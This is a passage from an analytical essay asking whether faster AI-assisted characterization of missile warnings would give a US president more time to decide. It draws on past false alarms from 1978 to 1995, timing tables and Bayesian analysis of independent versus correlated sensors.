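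John Stengel, a manager at Northrop Grumman, the defense contractor building the software, described a more cautious version to the defense news site C4ISRNET in January 2024. The program would flag a track that didn't look like a real missile but still show it to the operator, who would decide. In the Space Force account, the software would reduce the number of false events that operators see. Flagging a false track would save an operator only part of the time that hiding it would save. Stengel also pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Some of the software's benefit would therefore go to offsetting the extra false tracks from better satellites.

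The software was due to enter service in early 2025. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that engineers would install it in the ground stations of the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main US constellation of warning satellites. There is no known public announcement that this happened. In November 2026, Agahi still gave the project's 2024 status and wrote about what it could do "if successful".

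Machine learning could also make the assessment more informative. Hruby and Miller suggest comparing a new plume with the infrared signatures of earlier launches from the same location, to check that the launch is credible. A match could also identify the missile, and so its likely burn time and range. Programs could follow small differences in brightness and movement over several images to separate closely spaced objects, which may appear as one blur to a distant sensor. They could also correlate satellite and radar tracks with intelligence reports. Hruby and Miller cite reports that NORAD was already working on such a system, Pathfinder, to combine military, commercial and government sensor data. Agahi adds that AI could recognize unusual readings from a faulty sensor. That might shorten Hyten's first check after an alert.

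The largest saving would come from predicting the missile's path earlier. Hruby and Miller imagine a program that combines all the information from space and forecasts the path before any radar has found the missile. If officers accepted a forecast made at burnout, they could have their answer at about minute three instead of minute ten. Faster computing alone could not save those seven minutes, because officers now spend them waiting for an observation. They would have to rely on a prediction instead, so the value of the time saved depends on how far they can trust it.

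### The new satellites and their ground system

The Pentagon is replacing both the satellites and the software that handles their data. The successor to SBIRS, Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, will have two satellites in high orbits over the equator and two covering the polar regions. The contractor completed the first satellite in January 2026, but a crowded launch schedule has delayed its launch until at least October 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The polar satellites are due to launch in 2028 and 2030. The new satellites should be more sensitive than their predecessors, so they may detect faint plumes sooner.

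A separate agency, the Space Development Agency, is building the low-orbit constellation with processors on board. It plans at least 300 to 500 satellites, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. The satellites are to send tracks to the ground through laser links, and a ground system is to fuse them into three-dimensional tracks "in near real time". GAO doesn't say how many seconds this would take. It explains that processing matters more in low orbit because each satellite sees a given area for only about ten minutes, and its speed makes it harder to separate a target from the background. The network must therefore keep passing tracks from one satellite to the next, and the sensors in this design cannot work without fast software.

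The agency is still some way from that goal. In its demonstration phase, it tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight and sent raw data to the ground, but replaced a planned full test of the network with a series of smaller demonstrations. Raytheon gave up a contract for seven tracking satellites after underestimating the software work, including the work needed to deliver data to the ground in near real time. In August 2026, the agency's director said that checks on satellites launched in July were moving faster after a slow start (Jewett (2026), in *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*). According to its planning documents, the agency expects to reach full capability with the group of satellites it will begin launching in 2029.

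The new ground system, FORGE, is further along. In September 2025 the Colorado squadron that processes warning data accepted a version with new data-processing software. Its parent organization, Space Operations Command, said this would let the system work more accurately and "at a faster cadence". FORGE's main developer, SciTec (2025), said it had put machine learning "throughout the stack" and that the system could now detect more threats, and stealthier ones, sooner. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, had awarded SciTec a further $259 million for the project that April.

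SciTec's claim makes it harder to separate the time spent waiting for a signal from the time spent processing it. Better image processing can pick a weaker signal out of the noise, so a satellite might detect a plume while it is still faint or partly behind cloud. Software would then shorten a wait that looks physical. The most this could save is the time between the first usable light and the moment the older software would have detected it, and neither the company nor the Space Force has said how many seconds that is.

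### Five seconds from data to display

The clearest public target for processing speed comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In September 2026 it asked companies for a tool called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, which would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the tool should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It would attach a confidence score to each alert and could support anything from analyst review of every result to full automation.

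The solicitation concerns space and missile threats generally and is not for a nuclear-certified warning system. Peck discusses it alongside the defense of cities and bases with Patriot interceptors. Five seconds is a requirement for a product that companies had yet to supply, not a measured speed. Bidders were to demonstrate significant improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but Peck doesn't say how fast those systems are.

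Suppose the military did use such a tool for nuclear warning, and it cut the processing time after each new set of data arrives from 60 seconds to five. Suppose also that a solid-fuel missile rises through high cloud, burns for three minutes and comes within radar range at minute ten.

| New information | Data arrive | Result with 60 s of processing | Result with 5 s of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
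| Enough satellite sightings for a track | 0:50 | 1:50 | 0:55 |
| Engines burn out and the impact area narrows | 3:00 | 4:00 | 3:05 |
| Radar detects the missile | 10:00 | 11:00 | 10:05 |

Each result comes 55 seconds sooner, and the times in the second column don't change. The three savings can't be added together, because finishing the first analysis early doesn't make the engines burn out or the missile rise above the horizon any sooner. A commander who waits for radar gets a result after about ten minutes instead of eleven, a reduction of 8 percent.

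The 60 seconds are an assumption, and probably too high for the computing alone. If the present system needs ten seconds, the new one saves five. The descriptions of trajectories calculated "immediately" suggest that the computing time is already short. A real delay of a minute or more would probably consist mostly of people reading the screen and checking the result, as the warning operator does in Falcone and colleagues' vignette. A computer can make that work easier, but an officer may still need time to understand the display after it appears.

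### Large and mixed attacks

Proponents can reply that this example is too easy because a few ballistic missiles give a computer little to do. A future attack might combine hundreds of them with low-flying cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders, which maneuver through the upper atmosphere. Whiting told the Senate that China is developing gliders and a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit, both of which can approach from any direction to evade warning radars. He also noted that Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in mass salvos during its 12-day war with Israel in 2025.

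In such an attack, the processing grows much faster than the number of weapons. To match five tracks from one sensor with five from another, a system must consider 25 possible pairs. With 300 tracks from each, it must consider 90,000, and do so again as new data arrive. People fall behind much sooner than computers. If an operator spent ten seconds on each track, five tracks would take 50 seconds and 300 would take 50 minutes. The amount of data also jumps. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its tool to handle 20 to 30 megabytes in an ordinary minute and bursts of up to five gigabytes, more than 150 times as much. A system that needs five seconds on a quiet day could need far longer in an attack, unless its designers planned for the peak.

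Gliders add a further difficulty because they can turn, so the system has to keep revising its estimate of the target. A ballistic warhead's path is nearly fixed after burnout, so an accurate early estimate stays accurate. Hruby and Miller suggest training a program on possible missile types and flight characteristics so that it can match the movements seen so far to probable targets. They also note that the program predicts better the longer it tracks the missile, but this leaves the decision-maker less time. A better program could save time by reaching the same confidence after a shorter observation. But little flight data exists for these missiles, so engineers would have to train it partly on simulations.

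The reply is weaker for a mass attack by ballistic missiles alone. The United States designed its warning system for that case, and Hruby and Miller report that the radars must be able to track the many targets of a massive attack. Officers could also recognize a major attack from the first few dozen of the 300 tracks, all heading for North America. They need the remaining tracks to work out what the attacker is aiming at and which response would make sense.

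For cruise missiles and gliders, a lack of observations is often a bigger problem than a lack of computing power. A ground-level radar can't see a cruise missile flying 50 meters above the ground until it is about 25 kilometers away, because the Earth's curve hides it. Gliders fly lower than ballistic warheads, so ground radars also detect them later. Hruby and Miller cite a proposal for 24 satellites that would keep any missile in view of at least two sensors throughout the middle of its flight. Without such coverage, the computer would have no data for much of the flight. But the satellites would produce more data than people could sort in time, so the system would need fast software.

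## Are conferences and human judgment the slower steps?

Premise 2 is that characterization limits the president's time to deliberate more than the later steps do. American records from 1978 to 1980 partly support it. In those false alarms, the Pentagon center could have White House staff on the line within about a minute, and officers then usually took two to eight minutes to decide whether the warning was real. They spent much of that time waiting for more sensor data or looking for a computer fault. Seeing the same display a few seconds sooner would have made little difference, but better evidence could have saved minutes. The records contain no timings for the last steps, in which the president joins the call and hears the options, because none of these alarms got that far.

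### What the call has to settle

Most conferences under the 1980 procedure were routine missile display conferences, the lowest of its three levels. They connected four command posts, which were NORAD, the Pentagon center, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, about four a day, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, there were 69 conferences about possible threats, more than two a week. A conference ended when the NORAD commander judged whether the data showed a threat.

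At the next level, a threat assessment conference, officers had to order the first steps to protect American forces, such as preparing a command aircraft for takeoff. The Pentagon center could also set up a "NUCFLASH" call with the national security adviser, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes several types of call, including this one.

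Before choosing, the president needs to hear NORAD's assessment and how confident NORAD is in it, the strike options and their consequences, and how much time is left. The president must then prove their identity to give the order. Blair wrote that, on paper, the protocol allows enough time for these steps. A hurried briefing could easily leave out the deadline, and without it the president can't tell how long it is safe to keep asking questions.

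Officials have already shortened the discussion of options. President Carter complained that the book of war plans was too dense for a quick decision, and the military reduced it to a simpler list. A former aide to President Clinton compared the list to a "Denny's breakfast menu", Knight-Boyle reports. If a president wants an option that isn't on the list, STRATCOM's planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but lawyers and planning teams at three offices must review it first. In a crisis, the planners would not have time to build a new plan with hundreds of weapons.

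Critics of the system think these steps are too short. Blair (2007) called the process "going to war by checklist", and Lewis quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying the system was "not designed to debate the decision". Reducing the time officers spend checking a computer would help the president. But the president would do some of the deliberating during the call, so cutting the time advisers spend answering questions would remove deliberation that faster warning is supposed to protect.

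### Reaching and briefing the president

The best timings come from short memos by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom wrote them after serious alarms, during which the Pentagon center phoned him. In *Daily Report Item* (1978), he recorded that a threat assessment conference opened at 4:42 one afternoon and that the White House switchboard joined in the same minute. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), he noted that he was on another call within a minute of its start.

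Odom's most useful remark for premise 2 followed an alarm in October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he told Brzezinski that staff could have connected him and the president "instantly", but that the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

These times are for a switchboard and a staff officer. A president may also have to wake up, understand what the call is about and find the aide with the strike options. Much of the discussion at the November 2017 Senate hearing where Kehler testified was about a president who raises the idea of a nuclear strike without an imminent threat. Another witness, the Duke University professor Peter Feaver, said such a president would need many people's cooperation and that their questions would slow the process (Washington Times, 2017). This is weak evidence about how long a decision would take during an incoming attack,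 when officers start the conversation and follow a rehearsed procedure.

In a statement criticizing launch on warning, Blair gave the most specific estimate of the briefing's length. Blair said that in some scenarios the president would get a 30-second briefing after a three-minute assessment of the warning data, then have at most 12 minutes to choose, and probably closer to six. Thirty seconds of ordinary speech is about 75 words, barely enough to describe the attack, name a few options and give the deadline.

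Blair's numbers fit a short flight better than a long one. He gave three minutes for the assessment, half a minute for the briefing, six for the choice and three to transmit and execute the order. These add up to 12.5 minutes, which is within the 15 he gave for a missile from a forward-deployed submarine. On a 30-minute flight, 17.5 minutes would be left over, or 11.5 if the president took 12 minutes to choose. Blair may have allowed for slower detection, a longer conference, or time for the American missiles to get clear of their silos. Without knowing how those minutes would be used, one can't tell from his estimate which step limits the time available to decide.

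### Where the minutes went in past alarms

Two of the alarms in Odom's memos are the best evidence for premise 2. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast produced a high-confidence report that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom listened to NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The Pentagon's duty officer should strictly have opened a NUCFLASH call, but he held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

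In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Until a missile's path is clear, the warning system shows a "threat fan", the range of places where it could land. One fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the impacts were in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

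In both cases people were already on the line waiting for information, as expected from premise 2, but slow computing did not cause the wait. In October the radar system had promptly produced a confident but wrong answer. Software that recognized a falling rocket body could have ended the alarm early, but reaching the same wrong answer sooner would not have helped. In March, officers needed to see more of the flight.

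These cases also show that premise 2 depends heavily on what "characterization" means. Characterization took up most of the March conference if it includes everything officers must learn before they know what is coming, but probably very little if it means only the data processing that Mineiro, in the CSIS debate, proposed giving to machines.

The best-known American false alarm occurred on 9 November 1979, when test software on NORAD's computers was simulating a Soviet attack and its data appeared on the live warning display. Many accounts blame a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that version a distortion and adds that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) says the display showed the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command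 centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. The threat assessment conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may cover slightly different intervals.

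Doubts arose within a minute, but the officers took up to five more minutes to agree on a verdict by Brown's timing, or about seven more by the Foundation's. Part of their work was comparing one display with several sensor feeds, which software could do in seconds. A program that checked the warning computer might therefore have saved more time than one that characterized attacks faster. The incident doesn't show how long officers would take to accept a true warning, when the satellite data would match the display.

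The National Security Archive's account of the November alarm quotes a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, in which some of the delay was at the White House. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with a report of about 250 missiles. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, but he waited for confirmation of the launch and the intended targets before calling Carter. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before he planned to phone the president, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

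If the story is accurate, Brzezinski did not involve the president because he wanted a better characterization of the attack, which supports premise 2. But Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the call may have come during a different alarm. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, close to the time in the story.

That June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, which saw no sign of a launch, but SAC still ordered bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Investigators blamed a faulty chip, which was putting 2s where there should have been zeros.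 The chip was in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages, not in the computer that analyzed the sensor data, so speeding up that computer would not have helped.

Officers took much longer to close the incident than to recognize it as a false alarm. According to a Pentagon talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the threat assessment conference began about 25 minutes after the first threatening display and ended about six minutes later. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer called the conference to finish the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The half hour is therefore a poor measure of how long officers needed to decide whether the threat was real. The procedure was also hard to stop once it had started. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

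Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. By Budura's timings, the Pentagon center opened a display conference about two minutes after the false missiles appeared at SAC. NORAD reported on its sensors a minute later, and the conference ended a minute after that. The process took about four minutes, although the computers were no faster than before. Officers had seen the fault before and already suspected the equipment, which would not be true in a surprise attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists this alarm as a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, says it stayed below that level.

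Commanders responded by accepting a delay in one early step in return for fewer mistaken alerts. Under the new rule, described in Budura's paper, SAC would not prepare its forces until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence or the sensors' own data supported the warning.

In January 1995, a Russian missile alarm reportedly reached President Boris Yeltsin. A Russian radar crew had detected a research rocket launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crew. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Later accounts commonly give Russian officers five to eight minutes to work out that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Russia has published no log to confirm this, and there is no reliable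 timing for the call to Yeltsin or his briefing. Experts also disagree about how seriously his officers took the alarm.

If the usual account is right, Russian officers alerted their president while they were still tracking the rocket, so the two steps overlapped. The most useful fact they lacked was that the launch had been announced, and a government office already had that information. Faster radar processing would not have given it to them, though a system that matched radar tracks with announced launches might have. The incident involved a single research rocket, so it doesn't show how long an American conference about hundreds of missiles would take.

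In the table below, the times for June 1978 and March 1980 run from the start of the conference, those for 1995 run from detection, and the rest run from the first alarm.

| Alarm | Time to connect or convene | First doubts | Dismissal | What resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | White House switchboard in the same minute | Early, but not timed | 7 min | NORAD found a computer mistake |
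| 3 October 1979 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | No second radar confirmed the track, and the impact time passed |
| 9 November 1979 | Not recorded | Under 1 min | Under 6 min, or 8 min | Sensors contradicted the display |
| March 1980 | White House staff within 1 min | Not recorded | 5 min | Officers learned where the missiles landed |
| 3 June 1980 | About 25 min to the threat assessment conference | Within minutes | About 30 min to formal close | Sensors showed nothing, and the displays disagreed |
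| 6 June 1980 | About 2 min | Not recorded | About 4 min | NORAD reported on its sensors |
| January 1995 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 to 8 min, estimated | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

### How much each saving would add

These records and the published step times allow a rough comparison of the possible savings. Suppose usable data arrive one minute after launch, characterization takes two minutes, and transmitting and executing the order takes three. A short conference might take two minutes, as on 6 June 1980, and a long one seven, as in June 1978. Connecting and briefing the president might add one minute, for a total of three or eight. The flight lasts 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile or 15 for a missile from Blair's forward-deployed submarine. If the steps happen one after another, the president's decision window is as follows.

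| Change | 30-min flight, short conference | 30-min flight, long conference | 15-min flight, short conference | 15-min flight, long conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 min | 16 min | 6 min | 1 min |
| Halve characterization | 22 min | 17 min | 7 min | 2 min |
| Remove characterization | 23 min | 18 min | 8 min | 3 min |
| Halve conference and briefing | 22.5 min | 20 min | 7.5 min | 5 min |

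If characterization takes two minutes, halving the conference and briefing saves more time than removing characterization when the conference and briefing together take more than four minutes. The threat assessment conferences of 1978 and March 1980 were both longer than that, even without counting a presidential briefing. The display conference of 6 June was shorter. On the limited evidence available, shortening the conference is more often a better way to save time than speeding up characterization.

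The savings matter most in the last column, where the president has only one minute. If planners also allow seven minutes after the order instead of three, so that the American missiles can reach high altitude, the president is three minutes short. Removing characterization would still leave the president one minute short, while halving the conference and briefing would give the president one minute. For the submarine missile that explodes above North America after seven minutes, none of these changes would leave the president any time before the first explosions.

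Even the saving in the second row is probably too high for an attack by ordinary ballistic missiles, because it assumes that a computer removes a full minute. The calculation also assumes that the conference starts after characterization ends. In March 1980, the officers were still learning where the missiles would land while they talked, so some minutes in a long conference belong to both steps.

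### Steps that run at the same time

Officers start calling each other before the characterization is finished. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says that during the Cold War, NORAD's director contacted the sensor sites to check a launch while the Pentagon center opened a display conference. Hart and Goldwater add that the satellites and coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, whose officers evaluated it at the same time. Data from the other sensors went to NORAD first.

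When two steps run in parallel, only the slower one affects what follows:

**end of briefing = arrival of data + the longer of characterization and assembly + verdict + briefing**

Assembly here means getting everyone needed onto the call. Suppose the verdict takes one minute after both steps are complete, and the briefing takes half a minute.

| Characterization | Assembly | Briefing ends after data arrive |
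|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 3 min | 4.5 min |
| 1 min | 3 min | 4.5 min |
| 2 min | 2 min | 3.5 min |
| 2 min | 1 min | 3.5 min |
| 1 min | 1 min | 2.5 min |

If assembling the conference takes three minutes and characterization, done at the same time, takes two, cutting characterization to one minute saves no time because the officers still have to wait for the last person to join. Assembling the conference in two minutes would save a minute. Assembling it any faster would save no more time, because the officers would then have to wait for the characterization.

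A step is holding up the briefing if finishing it a minute earlier, with everything else unchanged, would end the briefing earlier. By this test, Odom's memos support the proponents. If everyone needed can join within a minute, as he did, then a two-minute characterization is the slower step and a faster computer saves up to a minute. But if the president is asleep or traveling and takes three minutes to reach, reaching the president is the slower step. Officers could also give their verdict before the president joins, so that the search for the president overlaps with more of the work and delays the briefing less.

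If officers must wait for radar confirmation, faster processing of the satellite data and quicker telephone calls will not make the briefing end any sooner.

### Could clearer output shorten the conference?

Proponents can reply that a better screen could have shortened the conference itself, because officers spent much of the 1979 and 1980 alarms reconciling what different screens showed. If a program had reported in the first minute that NORAD's display showed 200 missiles and no sensor had detected any, the officers would have had most of their answer. A computer could therefore save several minutes even if its calculations were only seconds faster.

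NORAD adopted simple versions of this idea after June 1980. It added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it, gave its officers a display of what the other command posts were receiving, and set an alarm to go off whenever a genuine warning message went out. These ordinary engineering fixes did not depend on machine learning. They dealt with errors inside the system, which are easier to resolve than uncertainty about what an enemy has launched.

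Officers may also want to know how a more complex program reached its result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argues that national leaders must understand what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive. He also warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask. Asking would use up some of the time the program saved, so keeping all of that time would mean skipping a check.

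Combining every source into one picture could also remove the comparison that exposed the error of November 1979. SAC and the Pentagon noticed the error quickly because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computer. If one program supplied every screen, all the officers could agree within seconds on a wrong assessment. Designers could keep the direct feeds, but officers would still have to compare them with the program's assessment.

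An exercise could test whether clearer output helps. Crews would face the same simulated events with the old display and the new one, in random order, including real attacks, faulty sensors and cases where the new software is wrong. Observers would record when the data arrived, when the last necessary person joined, when the commander gave a verdict and when the briefing ended. Someone playing the president would have to ask questions, because a briefing without them would be unrealistically short. Clearer output would have helped if briefings ended sooner with the new display and crews made no more mistakes. If verdicts came sooner but briefings ended at the same time, something else would be holding up the briefings.

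Researchers could also use logs of real conferences to compare how long conferences last before and after a change of software. At the rate of early 1980, NORAD's officers would hold nearly 140 conferences about possible threats each year, enough for such a comparison. Nearly all the conferences of that period ended without senior officers joining, so researchers could measure how long it takes to reach a verdict but would learn very little about how long it takes to brief a president.

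## Is a faster verdict as trustworthy?

Premise 3 is that the faster verdict is as trustworthy as the slower one. This is true if a computer does the same analysis of the same data more quickly. It is doubtful for the largest possible time saving, because officers could gain those minutes only by acting before a second kind of sensor confirms the attack. Speed is safest, and probably most useful, when it helps officers recognize a false alarm.

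### What "better characterization" can mean

A new program might give officers the same confidence sooner, more confidence in the same amount of time, or a faster verdict with less confidence. Officials, however, tend to promise both speed and accuracy.

Cutting the processing time from 60 seconds to five, as in the earlier example, can give the president 55 more seconds without making the verdict less reliable, because officers see the same result the old computer would have shown them. Comparing a plume with the infrared signatures of earlier launches does not save time, but it gives the president a better reason to believe or reject the warning. Forecasting a missile's path at burnout saves the seven-minute wait for radar, but it gives less confidence in the verdict.

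In regional wars, commanders already accept less certain warnings to get them sooner. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, describes a doctrine of "assured" warning that tolerates some false warnings to leave more time to alert regional forces. This trade is much harder to justify for warnings to the president, because a false one could lead to nuclear war, whereas a false warning to troops may only send them to a shelter for a few minutes.

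Engineers can make a similar trade by changing how much evidence a program needs before it raises an alarm. Marsh pointed out that reducing the chance of missing a real attack increases the chance of retaliating against a false one, and the reverse. This holds only if the data and the method of analysis stay the same. A better sensor or program can reduce both errors, and its designers can use the improvement for speed, accuracy or some of each. A claim that a system is faster therefore means little without its rates of missed attacks and false alarms at the moment it gives its verdict.

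### Why a single alarm proves so little

Real attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor produces mostly false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that one in every 10,000 events that the warning system examines is a real attack. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other events. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

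**chance of attack, given an alarm = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%**

The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of ten million events, with a second, independent sensor of the same quality added.

| | Real attacks | Other events | Share that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| One sensor raises an alarm | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
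| Both sensors raise an alarm | 980 | 10 | 99% |

One alarm makes an attack about 900 times as likely as before, but the chance is still only 9 percent, so the alarm is probably false. A second alarm makes an attack almost certain. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. However, requiring both alarms means the system confirms 980 of the 1,000 real attacks instead of 990.

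Speeding up the first sensor would only let officers learn a minute earlier that the chance of an attack was 9 percent. To raise that chance to 99 percent on its own, the sensor would have to flag only one harmless event in a million, instead of one in a thousand. A filter that removed 80 percent of the false alarms, as the Space Force's software did with false tracks in its trial, would raise the chance from 9 percent to 33 percent.

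Marsh's timetable put the second detection of an intercontinental missile between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, and allowed three minutes to carry out a launch order. A president willing to act on one sensor would have 20.5 minutes to decide, while one who waited for a late confirmation would have 17.5. If the sensors performed as in the example, waiting those three minutes for confirmation would raise the chance of an attack from 9 percent to 99 percent. That would be far more useful than getting the first verdict a few seconds earlier.

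Waiting is much harder during a submarine attack. If the missile's flight takes 12 minutes, then under Marsh's timetable the president has 2.5 minutes left after an early confirmation and none after a late one. The president might have to choose between acting on one sensor and giving up the chance to launch before impact.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If one event in 100 were an attack, as officers might believe in a severe crisis, a single alarm would mean a 91 percent chance of a real attack. Cold War practice had a similar effect. Blair said NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (evidence that an enemy was likely to attack), and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes his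 warning that high tension and one sensor's false alarm could together have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way.

Tension is not an observation of a missile, though, and *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, calls any such grading of warnings subjective. If officers assumed that one event in 100 was an attack when the true figure was still one in 10,000, they would mistake a 9 percent chance for a 91 percent chance, and faster software would only deliver the inflated figure sooner.

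### When two sensors share an error

The jump from 9 to 99 percent requires the two sensors' errors to be independent. Suppose instead that some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that always triggers a false alarm in the second sensor too.

| False alarms with a shared cause | Chance of attack when both sensors raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
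| All | 9% |

If one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, agreement between the sensors is no more reliable than a coin toss. This is the reason for dual phenomenology, the use of sensors that detect missiles by different physical means. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* traces a false alarm in October 1979 to a radar station at Mount Hebo, Oregon. A second radar might have repeated the mistake, but an infrared satellite would have detected no launch.

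Sensor fusion can weaken this protection without anyone noticing. Engineers might train the satellite and radar software on the same flawed simulations, so both make the same errors. A system might use the satellite's track to direct the radar, then accept a weaker echo there as confirmation. An intelligence report might rest on the same satellite data that raised the alarm. In each case the program would count one piece of evidence twice and show officers a confidence score that was too high. Designers can reduce the danger by having the software assess each sensor's data separately before combining the results, and by showing officers how many independent sources support the combined result.

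Marsh's estimates of the risk of accidental war depend heavily on false alarms from different kinds of sensor being independent. She used "launch on warning" for a policy of acting on one kind of sensor, and "launch under attack" for a policy that requires two. NORAD had recorded six serious false alarms in about six years, so she calculated that the average wait for a mistaken launch under the one-sensor policy was at least a year. Under the two-sensor policy, false alarms from both kinds of sensor would have to overlap for long enough to carry out a launch order. She assumed that alarms arrived at random, once a year on average, and that the second had to begin within 27 minutes of the first. That made the average wait at least 19,467 years. Both figures are minimums because a president could still decline to launch.

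The enormous difference between them shows the value of a second sensor, but it would shrink quickly if the sensors shared errors. If just one false alarm in 100 affected both kinds of sensor, a double alarm would occur about once a century. False alarms also don't always occur at random. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) reports that three more malfunctions set off American warning systems within months of the November 1979 alarm, and the fault of 3 June 1980 recurred three days later.

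### How long false alarms last

A false alarm is most dangerous if officers still can't explain it when the president has to decide. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, built a mathematical model of whether officers could explain an alarm in time. They concluded that leaders in a crisis would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning. They inferred from NORAD's data that, under that policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

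Even a small risk in each threat conference adds up over a crisis. NORAD held 255 conferences about possible threats in 1983, or about 21 every 30 days. If each had a 3 percent chance of lasting too long, the chance of at least one doing so in a 30-day crisis would be close to half.

But most of those conferences were not called over serious alarms. Marsh had already criticized an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey for counting all of them as false alarms. The number of conferences a year rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which she attributed to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to hold a conference. Over the same seven years, only six alarms led to a threat assessment conference.

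Barrett and colleagues adapted the 1986 model to estimate the risk per year. They assumed that the time officers need to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. If the average is *y* minutes and the president must decide within *w* minutes, then:

**chance that the alarm is still unresolved = e^(−w/y)**

They considered averages from one to six minutes and treated 3.5 as the most likely. For an American president acting on data from one kind of sensor, they put the most likely decision time at 20.25 minutes for an intercontinental missile and 3.25 minutes for a submarine-launched missile. Putting these values into the formula shows what different improvements would achieve.

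| Change | Chance unresolved, intercontinental missile | Chance unresolved, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31% | 40% |
| One more minute to decide | 0.23% | 30% |
| Alarms resolved one minute sooner on average | 0.03% | 27% |
| Average time to resolve an alarm halved | 0.001% | 16% |

For the intercontinental missile, an extra minute to decide reduces the risk by a quarter, while resolving alarms a minute sooner reduces it by nine-tenths. For the submarine-launched missile, the two changes reduce the risk about equally.

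This supports a stronger argument than the one officials usually make. Nearly every alarm is false, so software would be useful far more often for quickly explaining false alarms than for quickly confirming real attacks. It would improve safety more than it would add time to deliberate, because the president never has to make the decision if officers dismiss an alarm before calling. According to Blair, NORAD might even have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack. A program that promptly identified an ordinary breakdown, as Agahi suggests AI could do, would be especially valuable then.

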